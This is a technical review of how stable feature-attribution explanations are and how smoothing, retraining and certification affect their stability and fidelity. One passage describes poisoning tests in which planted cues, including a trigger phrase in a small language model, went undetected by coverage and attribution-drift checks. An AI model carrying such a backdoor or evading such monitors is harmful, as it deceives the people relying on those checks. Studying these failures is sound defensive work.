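For tabular data, Bhatt and colleagues average explanations over real records instead of noisy copies. They find the k training records nearest to the input, compute a SHAP explanation for each, and weight each explanation by 1 divided by its record's distance from the input. Records at distances of 1 and 3 therefore get weights of 75% and 25% after rescaling. The printed formula multiplies by the total weight where it should divide. Each averaged explanation requires k SHAP explanations, but the designer can compute those for the training records in advance.

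| Dataset | Average sensitivity, SHAP → neighbour average | Max-sensitivity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.68 → 0.52 | 1.94 → 1.93 |
| Iris flowers | 0.22 → 0.13 | 1.20 → 1.18 | 1.36 → 1.24 |
| Sepsis | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.83 → 0.72 | 2.33 → 2.61 |

Average sensitivity fell by roughly a third to a half, but worst-case sensitivity improved much less. For sepsis, the explanations also became more complex, from the equivalent of about 10 equally important features to about 14. This can happen when neighbours have different main reasons, because the average includes all of them.

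Bhatt and colleagues argue that averaging must help, based on a proposition about mixing two explanation methods with weights w and 1 − w:

sensitivity of the mixture ≤ w × sensitivity of the first + (1 − w) × sensitivity of the second

They conclude that the mixture is at most as sensitive as either method alone, but this doesn't follow. If the two sensitivities are 0.1 and 0.5, an equal mixture can have a sensitivity of up to 0.3, three times that of the steadier method. A constant explanation has a sensitivity of 0, so mixing it with anything that varies makes it more sensitive. A mixture is less sensitive than both methods only when their changes partly cancel. Only the experiment therefore supports neighbour averaging.

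The average also leaves out the applicant's own explanation. Suppose an applicant has all four problems in the loan model, and her two nearest neighbours are equally distant from her. One differs from her only in having a long credit history, and the other only in having low credit use. Neither neighbour has the joint penalty, so both have SHAP values of 0 for history and credit use. Her averaged explanation therefore also gives those features 0, although together they add 4 points to her score.

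### Reweighting integrated gradients

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, November 2026) reported by far the largest gain from changing only the explanation. Its method, ERIG, uses softmax weights to dampen irregular gradients along the path from the baseline to the input. A higher temperature τ makes these weights more even.

The change in an attribution can be split into two parts. One comes from changes in the weights, and its upper bound shrinks in proportion to 1/(2τ). The other comes from the model's response to the perturbation, and raising τ doesn't lower its upper bound.

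Across eleven convolutional networks and transformers, ERIG was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method, with negligible extra computation and comparable scores on ranking-based fidelity measures. Its improvement in stability over integrated gradients reached four orders of magnitude in some cases. When gains vary this widely, a few very large ratios could account for much of an average, so the 47-fold figure is not a reliable estimate of the gain on a particular model.

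### How a smoother model helps

Gradient explanations are stable when the model's gradient changes slowly as the input changes, but for methods that remove features, such as SHAP, it is enough that the model's output changes slowly.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, work out limits for these removal-based methods, which also include LIME and simple deletion of one feature. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. If the method replaces missing features with fixed baseline values, or with values drawn from the whole dataset, outputs for partial inputs obey the same limit L. If it draws values that are realistic given the remaining features, the limit rises to

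L + 2BM

where B is the largest possible size of the output and M measures how quickly the distribution of the missing features changes with the known ones. For independent features, M is 0. For two standardised Gaussian features, the formula in the paper gives M = 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5 and M = 5.0 at 0.99. If L and B are both 1, the limit therefore rises from 1 to about 11 for the highly correlated pair. Filling in realistic values avoids strange inputs, but the guarantee becomes much weaker.

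Lin and colleagues report that making a model smoother made its attributions more stable on synthetic and real data, in line with Khan and colleagues' results for astuteness. But a smaller L isn't always a real improvement, because scaling down the model's output also lowers L.

### Penalties and learning rates

A designer can ask for smoothness directly by adding a penalty to the training objective:

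minimise: prediction error + λ × penalty

A gradient penalty keeps the slopes small, while a curvature penalty keeps them from changing quickly. The curvature penalty stabilizes gradient explanations more directly, since a linear model with large weights has steep slopes but perfectly stable explanations. But it slows training because it requires second derivatives or approximations to them. According to Mehrpanah and colleagues, training with an explicit curvature penalty takes about four times as long as usual.

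Mehrpanah and colleagues propose raising the learning rate instead, which adds almost no computation. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and large steps tend to jump out of solutions where a small change in the weights greatly increases the error. This also affects how the model responds to input changes, because the first layer multiplies the input by weights, so a small change to one can act like a small change to the other. Under several idealised assumptions, including that training has nearly converged, they prove that raising the learning rate does not increase expected input curvature, at least approximately. In tests on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a higher learning rate made gradient explanations more stable with competitive accuracy, although the explicit penalty gave the highest accuracy.

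The gain often didn't carry over to attention maps. A higher learning rate enlarges the weights that produce the attention scores, which lets attention concentrate on fewer patches and so move further. To test this cause, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax attention with a version whose weights don't have to add up to 1, and the attention maps improved. They don't present this change as a finished remedy.

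### Self-explaining networks

A self-explaining network, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, produces its explanation as part of its prediction. As Subhash and colleagues describe it, the model has a linear form, but neural networks supply the coefficients, which depend on the input. With raw features, the output is

f(x) = θ₁(x)x₁ + θ₂(x)x₂ + …

and the coefficients θ(x) are the explanation. This form alone doesn't make the explanation useful, because the coefficients could change completely from one input to the next. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a stability term to the training objective:

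λ × ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

If the coefficients were constant near x, they would equal the gradient and the term would be zero. For the one-feature model f(x) = x², the coefficient is x but the slope is 2x, so the term is λ|x|. A large λ pushes the network to behave like a linear model around each input, which limits the functions it can learn. The method also requires building a new model, so it can't explain one already in use.

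### Adversarial training

Adversarial training was designed to protect predictions from attack. For each batch of training examples, it searches for the perturbations that increase the error most without changing any feature by more than ε, then updates the model on the perturbed examples. With a 40-step search, each update takes about 41 forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

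Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) show in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* why adversarial training also makes explanations simpler. In a linear model with weights w, the worst perturbation moves every feature by ε in the harmful direction, which shifts the model's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training therefore penalises that sum, much as Lasso does. If a feature is only weakly related to the correct label, relying on it can do more harm under attack than it does good otherwise, so training pushes its weight towards zero. In a single-layer model, each feature's integrated gradient is proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline, so sparse weights give sparse attributions.

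The effect also appeared in deep networks. This table shows how much the Gini index of integrated gradients rose (a higher index means a simpler explanation) and how much accuracy fell, compared with ordinary training. The last two columns are for a direct penalty on the absolute values of the weights.

| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, weight penalty | Accuracy lost |
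|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Clothing | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| Small photographs | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushrooms (tabular) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spam (tabular) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

The weight penalty did almost as well on tabular data, where the models were logistic regressions, and took less compute. It barely helped on images, since sparse weights in a deep network don't guarantee sparse attributions.

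This paper's evidence for stability is weaker. Chalasani and colleagues prove that, for single-layer models, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with an added term that rewards stable integrated gradients. But this term is an indirect measure of stability, computed from feature scores that explain the difference in *error* between an input and its neighbour. At the worst neighbour, those scores add up to the increase in error. The theorem therefore doesn't directly limit how much an explanation of the output changes, and the deep-network experiments measured only sparsity.

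*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the account of sparsity to two-layer ReLU networks, for a close variant of adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the allowed perturbation shrinks, training selects one of the most accurate classifiers, the one that minimises a combination of its complexity and the average sum of its absolute slopes. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same Euclidean length, but their absolute slopes add up to 1 and about 1.41, so this penalty favours the first, which uses a single feature.

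The preference for sparse gradients comes from limiting the change to each pixel separately. When Lunk and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, gradients did not become sparser. Small per-pixel limits increased sparsity on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

### Sparser but not always steadier

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* measured sparsity and stability together. It also tested an addition to adversarial training that blurs the network's internal feature maps after the first block, mixes them with learned weights, and adds the result to the originals. These are the results for gradient explanations, in the order ordinary / adversarial / adversarial with blurring:

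| Dataset | Accuracy | Gini index (higher is simpler) | Relative output stability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 89.9% / 79.9% / 80.3% | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 |
| Small photographs | 90.9% / 80.5% / 80.8% | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 |
| Larger photographs | 96.3% / 70.8% / 66.6% | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the heat maps more alike when the researchers added random noise to the images, and blurring helped further. However, adversarial training worsened relative output stability, and blurring only partly reversed this for both the gradient and integrated gradients.

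The two stability results don't necessarily conflict. Relative output stability divides the change in the explanation by the change in the output. Adversarial training makes the output change less, so this measure can get worse even if the explanation also changes less than before. The measure also exaggerates changes in near-zero attribution scores, which make up most of a sparse explanation. The noise test is more relevant for someone who wants similar images to have similar heat maps. In one study, 65 participants rated the maps from the blurred, adversarially trained models as more sufficient and trustworthy, but such ratings aren't evidence of fidelity.

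### Explaining a different model

Retraining doesn't improve the explanation of the original model. If a bank uses one model to refuse an applicant and takes its reasons from a smoother model trained on the same data, the reasons may not describe the decision. To avoid this, the bank has to use the smoother model for the decision too, and accept any loss of accuracy.

Chalasani and colleagues cite a reply from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who argue that ordinary training makes models rely on patterns that predict well but that tiny perturbations can reverse. A faithful explanation of such a model has to include those patterns, so people who want explanations that are both faithful and meaningful may have to change how they train the model. This is a good argument for replacing the model, but it doesn't justify presenting the new model's explanations as explanations of the old one.

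The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the budget. In Chalasani and colleagues' experiments on small photographs, accuracy fell by 0.57%, apparently with a budget of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* used a budget about 25 times as large, and the error rate rose from 9.1% to 19.5%. On the larger photographs it rose from 3.7% to 29.2%, although the budget was only 1/255 and the Gini index increased by just 0.02. A designer can train with several small budgets and stop when the extra errors outweigh the gain in stability. If even a small loss of accuracy is unacceptable, smoothing the explanation is the only one of these options that remains.

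## Guarantees that an explanation will hold

Smoothing and training can make explanations harder to disturb, but the evidence for this comes mostly from searches and random samples, which can miss the worst perturbation. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, trained a digit classifier to keep its gradient explanations similar under attack. Their search for harmful perturbations left more than 80% of the highest-scoring pixels in place, compared with 57% for an ordinary classifier. A better search might have done more damage, so the measured overlap is only an upper limit on the worst-case overlap. A guarantee gives a lower limit that holds for every perturbation it covers.

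Researchers have developed two kinds of guarantee. One ensures that the explanation barely changes when the input does. The other ensures that the *prediction* stays the same when the model is given more features in addition to those in the explanation.

### Certified overlap of the highest-scoring features

Levine and colleagues average an explanation over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does. Suppose every pixel's score lies between 0 and 1, and one pixel has an average score of s. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and a perturbation moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most ρ, the pixel's new average must lie between

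Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ρ/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + ρ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This holds for any model, because two nearby images have largely the same noisy copies. Here are the limits for σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03:

| Rank | Average score | Lowest possible after perturbation | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
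| 4 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The top two pixels are guaranteed to stay above the fourth, so they remain in the top three. The third and fourth could swap places, so the certified top-3 overlap is two out of three. In general, at least i of the top K pixels remain if the i-th highest score is guaranteed to stay above the (2K − i)-th.

Software has to estimate the averages, which adds error. With 50 noisy copies of a 224 × 224 colour image, each estimate could be off by 0.395 at 95% confidence, so a pixel would need a lead of at least 0.79. Levine and colleagues reduced the error to 0.031 by using 8,192 copies, but the guarantee for ordinary SmoothGrad was still too weak to be useful. They therefore proposed Sparsified SmoothGrad, which gives the highest-scoring pixels in each noisy copy (the top 10%, for example) a score of 1 and all others 0. A pixel's average is the share of copies in which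 it ranks near the top. This version had useful guarantees on ImageNet.

Those guarantees cover only tiny perturbations. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.03 allows at most 58 of the image's 150,528 values to change by one brightness step out of 255. The attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues could change every value by eight steps, which moves the image up to 400 times as far.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a related guarantee for circuits, the small parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a particular behaviour. They repeat the circuit search on random subsets of the example data. This lets them certify that a limited number of edits to the data wouldn't change which components are in the circuit.

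### Certifying explanations separately from predictions

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (August 2026) argued in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that explanations need their own certificates. Suppose two loan models are identical, except that one adds a large penalty for a field that is blank in every test record. They give the same outputs on the test data, so no check of accuracy or confidence on that data can distinguish them. But their gradients differ, and their decisions will too once applicants fill in the field. In a simulation of this kind, the flawed model's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41 when the unused feature became active.

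The argument depends on the explanation method. SHAP with a blank baseline would give the field zero credit in both models, because the field is always blank.

Shakhovska and colleagues propose several ways to certify that an explanation is stable. For additive models, tree ensembles and small surrogates, an evaluator can use the model itself to derive a limit on how fast the explanation can change. For deep networks, smoothing the explanation sets such a limit. Their main method, a conformal bound, uses measurements on past cases to set a limit for a new one. For example, an evaluator could compute the local Lipschitz estimate for 99 inputs. If the next input comes from the same source, there is at least a 90% chance that its estimate is no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99.

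The conformal step works without any knowledge of the network, but its guarantee is weaker than a worst-case one. Up to 10% of inputs may exceed the limit. The estimates also come from sampled neighbours, so the limit applies only to the estimate that the same sampling would produce for the new input, and the input's worst neighbour may exceed it.

The figure that the paper cites as a test of this certificate on a deep network shows something else. The main experiments instead measure how far a model's overall attribution profile drifts from a reference profile (1 minus their cosine similarity). A model passes if this drift is at most 0.20 and its coverage is at least 0.88. Coverage is the share of cases in which a set of likely labels includes the correct one. These are results for a classifier that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward most:

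| Stress | Coverage | Drift of the attribution profile |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from May instead of January | 0.93 → 0.82 | little change |
| 300 training messages instead of 4,000 | 0.91 with 300 | 0.13 → 0.33 |
| Removing 70% of the model's weights | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Poisoned training data | 0.90 throughout | 0.10 → 0.18 |

Coverage and drift fail under different stresses, so it is worth measuring both. However, both can miss a poisoned model. In one test, the researchers planted a rare cue in the training messages, and the model then misclassified 88% of the messages they added it to, up from 28%. Drift rose with the success of the attack but stayed below the limit of 0.20, so the poisoned model would have passed. In a similar test on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a planted phrase worked almost every time, and neither coverage nor explanations of clean messages revealed it.

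None of these tests measures how an explanation responds to a small change in the input. Shakhovska and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean closeness to the reference profile, so an accurate explanation of a compromised model would get a low fidelity score.

### Multiplicative smoothing

For guarantees about the prediction, an explanation is a set of selected features, and the model receives only those features, with the rest set to zero. In an example from *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023), a vision transformer labels a photograph "goldfish" and is still 96% confident when it receives only the quarter of the image that SHAP ranks highest. Revealing one more patch changes the label to "axolotl".

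An explanation is **hard stable** with radius r if revealing up to r more features never changes the predicted class. If an explanation selects 16 of an image's 64 patches, there are about 280 trillion ways to reveal some of the other 48, far too many to check.

Multiplicative smoothing replaces the model with one that is easier to analyse. The smoothed model averages the original model's outputs over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ. If two selections differ in r features, the original model receives the same input for both unless the mask keeps at least one of those r features, which happens with probability at most rλ. Class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the two averages differ by at most rλ. The smoothed model is therefore Lipschitz continuous, with constant λ, in the number of features revealed or hidden.

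The leading class can therefore lose at most rλ, and the runner-up can gain at most rλ. If their probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the prediction is safe up to a certified radius of

r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

With probabilities of 0.85 and 0.05 and λ = 1/4, r is 1.6, so revealing any one patch is safe. If λ were 1/8 instead, r would be 3.2, so revealing any three patches would be safe.

The radius can never exceed 1/(2λ), so λ must be 1/2 or less to guarantee even one feature. This severely restricts the model's input. At λ = 1/8, the smoothed model receives an average of eight patches from a full image, and only two of the 16 patches in the explanation. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their models on masked inputs, but accuracy still fell as λ decreased. It fell most for ResNet50 and less for the vision transformer and the 2019 language model RoBERTa. Xue and colleagues describe the loss as small,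 but a 2025 paper with two of the same authors describes it as significant.

The guarantee involves no sampling error, because Xue and colleagues link the masks so that only 64 are possible and run the model on all of them. But it is conservative. The certified radius at λ = 1/8 is at most four patches out of 64, whereas when they searched for harmful additions, the prediction often survived additions of up to half the image. The true limit lies between these two figures.

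### Soft stability

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) measure how often the prediction stays the same instead of whether it always does. Their **stability rate** is the probability that the prediction is unchanged when a random set of up to r further features is revealed, with every such set equally likely. This approach, which they call soft stability, needs no smoothing.

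Suppose the bank refuses anyone who scores 4 or more in the loan model, and an explanation selects only the delinquency. The delinquency alone scores 3, so the model approves. There are four ways to reveal at most one more feature, including revealing none, and only revealing the recent inquiries changes the decision. The stability rate at radius 1 is therefore 3/4. At radius 2, three of the seven possible sets leave the decision unchanged, so the rate is 3/7.

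With more features, an evaluator can reveal N random sets and count how often the prediction stays the same. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an average of N independent yes-or-no results:

P( |estimated rate − true rate| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

To keep this probability at or below δ, set the right-hand side to at most δ and solve for N:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.1 and 90% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.1, which gives ln(20)/0.02 = 149.8, or 150 samples. If the prediction stays the same in 145 of them, the estimate is 0.967, and the true rate is at least 0.867 with 90% confidence. Halving the error to 0.05 takes 600 samples, and neither sample size depends on the number of features.

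Jin and colleagues tested a vision transformer and two ResNets on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and RoBERTa on about 10,700 tweets. Each explanation selected the top 25% of image patches or tokens. For images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, ahead of integrated gradients and another gradient-based method, and every method outperformed random selection. For tweets, the methods had similar rates. Explanations that look alike can have very different rates. In a post on the blog DebugML, the researchers show similar LIME and SHAP explanations of one image with rates of 0.37 and 0.76 at radius 2.

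LIME's good result is surprising because it was the least stable method in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's 2018 digit experiment. But that experiment measured how much the explanation changed with the input, while the stability rate uses one input and one explanation, so a method can score very differently on the two measures.

Soft stability gave informative results at much larger radii than multiplicative smoothing. Its guarantees, which Jin and colleagues call stronger, cover more additions only by allowing exceptions, which can be important. With 147 unselected patches, almost 99% of the sets of up to two patches contain exactly two. If one patch always changes the prediction, it appears in only 1.4% of the sets, so the stability rate is 98.6% even though a single patch can overturn the result. Calculating the rate separately for each set size and reporting the lowest, an alternative that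 the paper mentions, would reduce this problem.

The paper also uses sampling to certify hard stability when none of the sampled sets changes the prediction. Hard stability requires that no set change the prediction, but 150 such samples show only, with 90% confidence, that at most 1.5% of the sets do.

Mild smoothing can raise the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. Keeping each feature with probability λ multiplies the gap between the rate's theoretical lower limit and 1 by λ. For example, if the limit is 0.6, λ = 0.75 raises it to 0.7. A higher limit doesn't guarantee a higher rate, but the rate generally rose in the experiments, most clearly for the ResNets.

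### Fidelity, simplicity and the model covered

| Guarantee | What it limits | Changes covered | Model explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified top-k overlap | Change in the list of top features | Every perturbation up to a set distance | Original, with a smoothed explanation |
| Conformal bound | Measured change in the explanation | Sampled neighbours, for most new inputs | Original |
| Multiplicative smoothing | Change in the predicted class | Every addition of up to r features | Smoothed |
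| Soft stability | Change in the predicted class | A measured share of random additions | Original, or mildly smoothed |

None of these guarantees requires the explanation to be faithful. The theorem behind certified overlap applies to any scores between 0 and 1, so a fixed picture that ignores the model would get an almost perfect certificate. Soft stability compares predictions with the one produced by the selected features alone, which may differ from the model's original prediction. In the loan example, the delinquency alone leads to approval, although the bank refused the applicant. An evaluator therefore has to check separately that the selected features reproduce the original prediction. Even if they do, the model may have relied mainly on other features.

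The guarantees don't require simplicity either. An explanation that selects every feature is perfectly stable, because no features are left to reveal. Xue and colleagues looked for shorter explanations by adding features in order of their scores until the prediction was safe for a radius of one. SHAP tended to need the fewest features and the plain gradient the most, but the differences were often small.

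A bank that relies on multiplicative smoothing must make its decisions with the smoothed model, since the guarantee doesn't cover the original. With certified overlap or soft stability, the bank can keep its existing model.

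## When stability and fidelity conflict

Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation, one that is the same for every input, is perfectly stable. But if the explanation is a list of the model's slopes, a constant list is accurate only for a linear model. The model 3a + 2b has slopes of 3 and 2 at every input, so the list (3, 2) is perfectly stable and perfectly faithful. If a model's slopes change from one input to the next, an accurate list has to change too.

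### Fidelity at different scales

The model f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) is a straight line with a fine ripple. Its slope is 11 at x = 0 and −9 at x = 0.00314, although the outputs differ by only 0.003. Any single slope given for both inputs is wrong by at least 10 at one of them.

Smoothing removes nearly all of this instability. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 gives 1.00004 at the first input and 0.99996 at the second. Whether the smoothed slope is also less faithful depends on the size of the change that someone wants to predict. These are the predictions for changes starting at x = 0:

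| Change in input | True change in output | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from the smoothed slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0019 | 0.0114 | 0.0209 | 0.0019 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 5.5 | 0.500 |

The gradient is more accurate for changes below about 0.0019, and the smoothed slope is more accurate for larger ones. An engineer looking for numerical faults might care about the smallest changes, but they don't matter to someone who wants to know the effect of a large change in income.

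Yeh and colleagues give an example of a model with two features that responds to only one at a time and switches between them in narrow stripes. At the input (20, 11.9), the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the second feature seems irrelevant. But raising it to 15.9 increases the output to 18. Smoothing over a wide area gives slopes of (0.5, 0.5), which predict this increase exactly.

If the perturbations are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the slopes with the lowest infidelity (the mean squared error in the predicted output changes) are the ones that SmoothGrad gives with noise of the same σ. This result follows from Yeh and colleagues' general formula for the best explanation, and it is also why C-LIME's linear fit converges to SmoothGrad's output. For the ripple model and perturbations of standard deviation 0.001, the best slope at x = 0 is 7.1. The slope is too steep with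 less smoothing and too shallow with more. Infidelity therefore falls as smoothing increases, until the noise has the same σ as the perturbations the evaluator chose, and then rises.

An explanation can also be too unstable to be faithful. Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation's predictions change much more between neighbouring inputs than the model's output does, the explanation must be inaccurate somewhere in that neighbourhood. In the ripple model, the gradient predicts that increasing the input by 0.5 will change the output by 5.5 from one starting point and by −4.5 from its neighbour, but the true change is about 0.5 from both.

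### Two theorems about smoothing

Yeh and colleagues' first theorem limits the max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation:

max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation at x ≤ average max-sensitivity of the original explanation around x

The average uses the same weights as the smoothing. The right-hand side depends on the neighbours of x as well as x itself, so smoothing can still make an explanation less stable at a particular input. For example, the model max(0, x) has a slope of 1 everywhere near x = 1, so the slope's max-sensitivity within a radius of 0.1 is zero. Smoothing with a standard deviation of 1 mixes in slopes of 0 from inputs below 0, which raises the max-sensitivity to 0.025.

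The second theorem limits infidelity:

infidelity of the smoothed explanation at x ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original explanation around x

C₁ compares how much the model's response to a perturbation varies between x and its neighbours with how badly the neighbours' explanations predict the response at x. It is small when the explanations are much more erratic than the model's responses. C₂ measures how far the neighbours' errors fail to cancel. It is 1 if the errors are all the same and close to 0 if positive and negative errors balance. Both constants are worst cases over all inputs.

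The paper states the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2 (about 0.71), but the factor is positive only if C₁ is below 1/4. At C₁ = 0.5, the formula would require a mean squared error to be negative. The limit guarantees an improvement on the average only if C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁. If C₁ is 0.04, for example, C₂ must be below 0.6.

In the ripple model, the theorem's usefulness depends on the size of the input changes. For changes of 0.5, both constants are below 0.0001, so the theorem guarantees that smoothing greatly reduces infidelity. For changes of 0.0001, C₁ is about 1 and the theorem doesn't apply. Smoothing increases infidelity at that scale.

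### Moderate and heavy smoothing

Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing on 50 images from each dataset, averaging each explanation over copies in which every pixel value could move by up to 0.2:

| Explanation | Max-sensitivity, before → after | Infidelity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, digits | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| Integrated gradients as slopes, digits | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
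| Gradient × input, digits | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| Gradient × input, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| Gradient × input, large photographs (ImageNet) | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

Smoothing didn't increase infidelity in any of the comparisons. It improved stability less consistently, since the stability figure for gradient × input on CIFAR-10 didn't change. The infidelity tests used large perturbations. Those for the first two rows replaced the whole image with a noisy baseline, and the others deleted square patches. Smoothing is most likely to help with perturbations this large, and the experiment didn't test small ones.

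In the full results, stability and fidelity conflicted on ImageNet but not on digits. On ImageNet, the square-removal attribution was the least stable method but had the lowest infidelity, at 0.04. A smoothed version of guided backpropagation was the most stable, with a max-sensitivity of 0.41, but its infidelity was 0.15. On digits, square removal was the best on both measures.

Lowering an explanation's infidelity score may also do little to help people. In another experiment, 16 people looked at explanations and guessed whether a model relied on a picture or on its caption. Smoothing the gradient lowered its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people's accuracy rose only from 47% to 50%. With an explanation built to minimise infidelity for this specific question, they were right 88% of the time.

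When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on digits, max-sensitivity kept falling. Infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose, so the most stable explanations were not the most faithful.

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, focus on when stability reduces faithfulness. They prove that the stability of an explanation depends on the stability of the model, so explanations of a robust model are stable without any loss of faithfulness. For other models, smoothing makes explanations strictly more stable but may make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and support it with experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures. Two years earlier, *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* had also identified a trade-off between the accuracy and robustness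 of heat maps.

These results are compatible with Yeh and colleagues' theorem, which gives conditions under which smoothing improves fidelity. Tan and Tian show that smoothing can also reduce it. Neither paper supports a general rule that greater stability comes with higher or lower fidelity.

Whether stabilising an explanation lowers its fidelity can depend on how fidelity is measured. The stabilising method in *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) slightly lowered some explanations' scores on the usual faithfulness measures, but greatly raised their scores on "robust" versions of the same measures. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues instead treat the plain gradient as the standard. They argue that gradient heat maps look grainy because ReLU networks themselves make sharp transitions, sometimes relying on single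 pixels. Methods such as SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM in effect explain a smoother surrogate of the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the resulting loss the "explanation gap", and measure it by how much less fine detail the surrogate's heat map contains.

By this standard, removing fine detail always counts as a loss, even if the smoother map better predicts the effect of large changes. The measure can also miss serious errors because it uses only the amount of detail at each scale. That amount stays the same if every score in a heat map moves ten pixels to the left, with scores that leave one edge re-entering at the other. The explanation gap is therefore better evidence of what smoothing removes than of whether the remaining explanation is correct.

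### Explanations that tell people what to change

A refused loan applicant may want to know which way to change her application, rather than how steeply the model's output varies. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution recourse sensitive if it always points towards a change that would achieve the person's goal, whenever such a change is within reach. They prove that for almost any goal that depends only on the model's output before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no attribution can be both recourse sensitive and continuous. Continuity is a weak form of stability, since it lets an explanation change quickly as long as it never jumps.

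The model f(x) = |x| shows why. Suppose people can move x by at most 1 and want to raise the output by at least 0.5.

- Anyone below −0.25 has to move left, so the score must be negative.
- Anyone above 0.25 has to move right, so the score must be positive.
- Anyone in between can succeed by moving either way. The score can have either sign, but it can't be zero, because zero gives no direction.

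A continuous score that goes from negative to positive must pass through zero. So somewhere between −0.25 and 0.25, the score is no help to a person who could have succeeded.

SmoothGrad is continuous, and it fails at x = 0, where the slopes of −1 on one side and 1 on the other average to zero. Zero is still a fair summary of the model there, and no other single slope has lower infidelity for Gaussian perturbations. The theorem therefore concerns a conflict between stability and *usefulness*, which isn't the same as fidelity.

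The paper's practical example comes from van Erven's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. In it, a model accepts a photograph only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If they are equally bright, making the background either darker or lighter would help. For one such photograph, the gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad gave every pixel a score of zero. SHAP and LIME also gave flat maps, which don't help because brightening or darkening the whole picture equally doesn't change the contrast.

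The theorem doesn't cover every model or every goal. A linear model has no conflict, because the same direction works for everyone. The conflict can also disappear if people can't move far. Suppose the goal in the |x| example is an output of at least 1, and nobody can move by more than 0.8. People between −0.2 and 0.2 then can't succeed, so the score can pass through zero there without misdirecting anyone who could reach the goal. Fokkema and colleagues nevertheless expect the problem to arise for most non-trivial models, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with a squared feature. The theorem applies to a single fixed model, whereas the earlier result about rankings of correlated features depends on retraining.

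### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have received a different decision, such as "the bank would have approved you if your credit use had been lower". The nearest such input always gives a usable direction, so the theorem implies that for some models these explanations must change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses everyone inside a circle. All points on the edge are equally far from the centre, so a small move from just left of the centre to just right of it switches the nearest edge point from the left side to the right.

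The loan model behaves in the same way because its joint penalty is 4 times the product of the values for credit history and credit use. Suppose two applicants have no other problems, and the bank approves anyone whose joint penalty is at most 0.4:

| Applicant | Current values (history, credit use) | Nearest values that lead to approval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.91, 0.89 | 0.787, 0.127 |
| Second | 0.89, 0.91 | 0.127, 0.787 |

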